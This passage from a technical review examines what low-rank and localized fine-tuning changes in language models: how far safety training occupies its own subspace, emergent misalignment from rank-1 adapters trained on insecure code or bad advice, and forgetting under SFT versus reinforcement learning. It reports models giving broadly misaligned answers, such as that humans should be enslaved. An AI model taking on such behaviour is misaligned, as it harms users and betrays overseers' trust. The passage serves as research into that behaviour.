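But unrelated directions would also have low similarity. With thousands of dimensions, the largest similarity across all the model's matrices would be roughly 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. The safety update could also overlap with any of the thousands of directions outside the strongest eight. LoRA updates for finance and programming were less separate and did more damage, so safety may interfere less than some other tasks, but this is far from showing that it has its own subspace.

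Other work suggests that the overlap varies. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that LoRA usually produces weaker safety training than full fine-tuning, and attributes this to directions that mix safety with unrelated concepts. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much safety tuning would conflict with general ability. Tuning the quarter of heads with the least conflict gave an average general-ability score of 61.3, compared with 56.0 for the quarter with the most.

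### How the positive and negative findings fit together

The studies differ in which property they tested:

| Study | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, for most of DPO's effect | Indirect evidence | No, the neurons also serve helpfulness |
| Zong and colleagues | MLP weights, for 61% of selected refusals | Not tested | No, harmless requests were refused too |
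| Chaudhury | Middle-layer activations, for a shift in preference | Not the main test | Not tested |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, for the whole update | Not tested for separate parts | Nearly, in an artificial language |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No, for the directions examined |

Changing a small share of a model's weights can affect its safety behaviour, so some parts of the model are probably necessary for that behaviour, though they may also have other functions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats localized components as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular. It cautions that they don't establish a strong version of the wrapper account, in which safety as a whole is an added filter.

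The results from Jain and Ponkshe seem harder to reconcile because both concern exclusivity, but they may differ because Jain and colleagues found selectivity in the *input* directions of an update, while Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates onto *output* directions. Suppose safety training adds s₁uz₁ᵀ to a matrix and mathematics training adds s₂uz₂ᵀ. If only harmful requests have a component along z₁ and only mathematics inputs have one along z₂, the two updates never act on the same input. Both change the output along u, so projecting onto u keeps both updates and projecting it out removes both. Repeating the projection test with input directions would show whether this explains the difference in real models.

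## Whether a small weight change means a small change in behaviour

Researchers often call fine-tuning shallow when it changes few weights or changes them in few directions. "Shallow" can mean that training added little the model didn't already have, or that it affected only a narrow part of the model's behaviour. Training just 13 parameters can improve a model's mathematical reasoning, which is evidence that the model already had most of what it needed for mathematics. But a small update doesn't necessarily have a narrow effect, because a tiny adapter can make a model misbehave on many subjects. The size of a weight update is also a poor predictor of what a model forgets.

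### Broad misbehaviour from rank-1 adapters

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then answered questions unrelated to programming with disturbing claims, for example that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026). They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model judge them. Misaligned answers increased sharply soon after training began.

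Other parts of the original account held up less well. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent link. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and keep further bad advice from misaligning it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

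Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured how the effect depends on rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, with adapters on all its linear layers. Rank 1 therefore meant one direction per matrix and about 8 million trained parameters in total.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
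| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

In separate runs at rank 32, training on insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misaligned answers than the control, training on secure code. When all weights were trained, the difference was close to zero. The model with all weights trained often replied with code instead of prose, but even its coherent prose answers were rarely misaligned. Yet its activations moved about 1.75 times as far from the original model's as the rank-1 model's did, so the smaller internal change had the wider effect on behaviour in this experiment.

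Low rank doesn't always have this effect. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at any rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 ranks in a version of the 32B model specialised for code. The rate of misaligned answers peaked at only about 2%, at around rank 50, and most of those answers came from two questions.

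Confining the update to one layer doesn't reliably limit its effects either. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* describes adapters each applied to a single layer of the same code model. Those on layers 21 and 41 made the model broadly misaligned, while one on layer 51 had almost no effect. Steering vectors extracted from the adapters only partly reproduced the behaviour and made the answers less coherent.

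High-rank updates can have equally broad effects. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, 22% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. When they kept only some of this update's directions, the rate rose steadily with the number kept. Changing only the context of the training data, by presenting the insecure code as a requested security exercise, reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero at the same rank.

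These results show that a low-rank or localized update can have wide effects on behaviour. However, all of the training was supervised, on deliberately harmful examples, so the results aren't evidence that preference tuning usually has such wide effects.

### Selecting a persona or learning one

A small weight change can have wide effects on behaviour if it selects something the model has already learned. The thousands of insecure code examples used for fine-tuning contain no opinions about women or about ruling the world, so the content of the misaligned answers must come mostly from earlier training. Fine-tuning may only make the model more likely to answer as a character who holds such opinions.

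Several findings support this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a sparse-autoencoder feature that steers the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activate this feature most. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

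Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction from the average difference between a tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the activations of a different model with the same pretraining made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction computed from that model cut the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect.

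Such a direction could also separate misaligned from aligned text in the base model's activations. This is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise misaligned text without being disposed to write it. Adding the direction to the base model mostly made it incoherent. The direction used in the successful transplant came from a fine-tuned model, so it may have contained something learned during fine-tuning.

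Different narrow datasets probably change behaviour through more than one direction in the model's activations. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that different narrow datasets lead to similar directions. But when Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the directions in which activations vary most in general, the directions from code and from medical, financial and sports advice had cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on code.

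A better test of whether the adapter selects an existing persona would be to find the direction using only the original model and check whether it produces the same range of misaligned answers. Another test, similar to Jain and colleagues' use of a control model never trained on stories with twists, would be to train the same adapter on a model pretrained without text about malicious characters. An adapter that selects an existing persona should work poorly in that model, so if it works just as quickly, it must be teaching the behaviour.

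Even if selection is the right explanation, the change is shallow only in that it adds little. Users would still see the new behaviour on many subjects.

### Forgetting at equal performance

Forgetting is another kind of change outside the training task. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT because it updates fewer weights. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) similarly suggests that SFT's much larger updates overwrite what a model learned earlier.

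Shenfeld and colleagues tested such explanations against one based on the model's outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). With either method, a model can learn more of the new task by forgetting more, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell much more. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

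To find out what predicts forgetting, they needed many more runs, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Using about 500 runs per method, they fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change.

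| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Both versions of KL divergence were measured on the new task, so the prediction required no examples of the old task. The best predictor compares the two models in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty, so it is large when the tuned model almost never gives answers that the original often gave.

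Sparsity and rank have no R² values. In 32-bit training no update was sparse, and every method produced full-rank updates, so neither property could explain differences in forgetting. For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, which is still high. The published R² values for weight changes cover only the small classifier.

The modest score for Fisher-weighted change is surprising, because the Fisher information matrix determines how much KL divergence a small update causes, and Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task. They probably used only one sensitivity value per weight, since the full matrix would be enormous. That would miss how changes to different weights combine, which Shiromani found matters a great deal in reinforcement-learning updates.

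### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, using three phrasings with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%. If one samples answers from it and keeps only the correct ones, the phrasings have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In general, if p(S) is the original probability of a correct answer, this filtering gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\ \text{ for correct } y, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log p(S).$$

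This distribution has the lowest divergence from the original of any that is always correct. In the example, that divergence is 0.69. If SFT instead trained the model to use only the third phrasing, the model would be equally accurate, but its divergence would be 3.0.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training, which in effect repeats this filtering, ends at the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof measures closeness by the KL divergence averaged over the tuned model's answers, which was the slightly weaker predictor of forgetting.

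Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and also makes wrong answers less likely. Separate experiments tested these two differences. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which makes wrong answers from another model less likely, behaved more like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training used wrong ones.

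In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels for each digit that were closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT on other labels there came from the output distribution it reached, not from the algorithm itself.

### Replications and challenges

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT on answers the original model generated before training still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by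 reinforcement learning, and much more when they learned them by SFT.

Training on a model's own answers may protect old abilities mainly when the model already gives some useful answers to the new task. Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple probability curves. When the starting curve had a single peak, over the old behaviour, the equivalent of reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the equivalent of SFT. It forgot less when the curve also had a second peak near the new behaviour.

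Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the view that SFT must cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They compared two SFT runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but retained 9.3 points more on old tasks. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

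An on-policy method still had some advantage over SFT. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. With settings chosen for both learning the new task and retaining old ones, the two methods did about equally well on science and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on old tasks, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

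These results are compatible with the KL account, since a lower learning rate may also keep a model's outputs closer to the original. They are harder to reconcile with an account based on weights, because Joshi and colleagues tracked the total, Euclidean and largest weight changes, and none of these distinguished runs with severe forgetting from those without it. Most of the drops in score were on tests that require written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so the models may have retained some of the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten.

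KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between them in 7B and 8B models. On one training dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting, but on another the relationship was often reversed. Each correlation used only six data points, so the reversal is weak evidence against the link.

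In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence. The study measured divergence on the old tasks, so it doesn't directly test a prediction based on divergence on the new task. The reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

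There is a theoretical reason why divergence on the new task might fail as a predictor. A model could answer every new-task question exactly as before and still have changed completely on other subjects. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) instead derives a limit from the divergence on the old task:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}},$$

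where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D̄ is the average divergence per token. For answers of 100 tokens scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.02, the bound allows the model to lose everything. Divergence on the new task gives similar protection only if the old and new tasks are sufficiently alike.

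### Which measure predicts what

| Measure | What it helps predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | How far singular values and directions can move | Which behaviours change, and whether the model forgets |
| Sparsity | How much data is needed to send the update | Whether training moved the other weights before rounding |
| Rank | How many numbers are needed to store the update | How many subjects the new behaviour affects |
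| Output KL on the new task | Forgetting, in several experiments | Changes on unrelated prompts |
| Output KL on old tasks | An upper limit on lost performance there | Changes on prompts nobody tested |

Emergent misalignment shows why the choice of prompts matters. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's runs with all weights trained, the model wrote insecure code 9.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the rank-1 model. The fully trained model had probably moved further from the original on coding prompts, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers on other prompts. KL divergence on coding prompts alone would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order by misalignment.

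Directly testing old abilities avoids this problem, and a few tests may be enough. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led them to choose the same training settings as their full set of nine.
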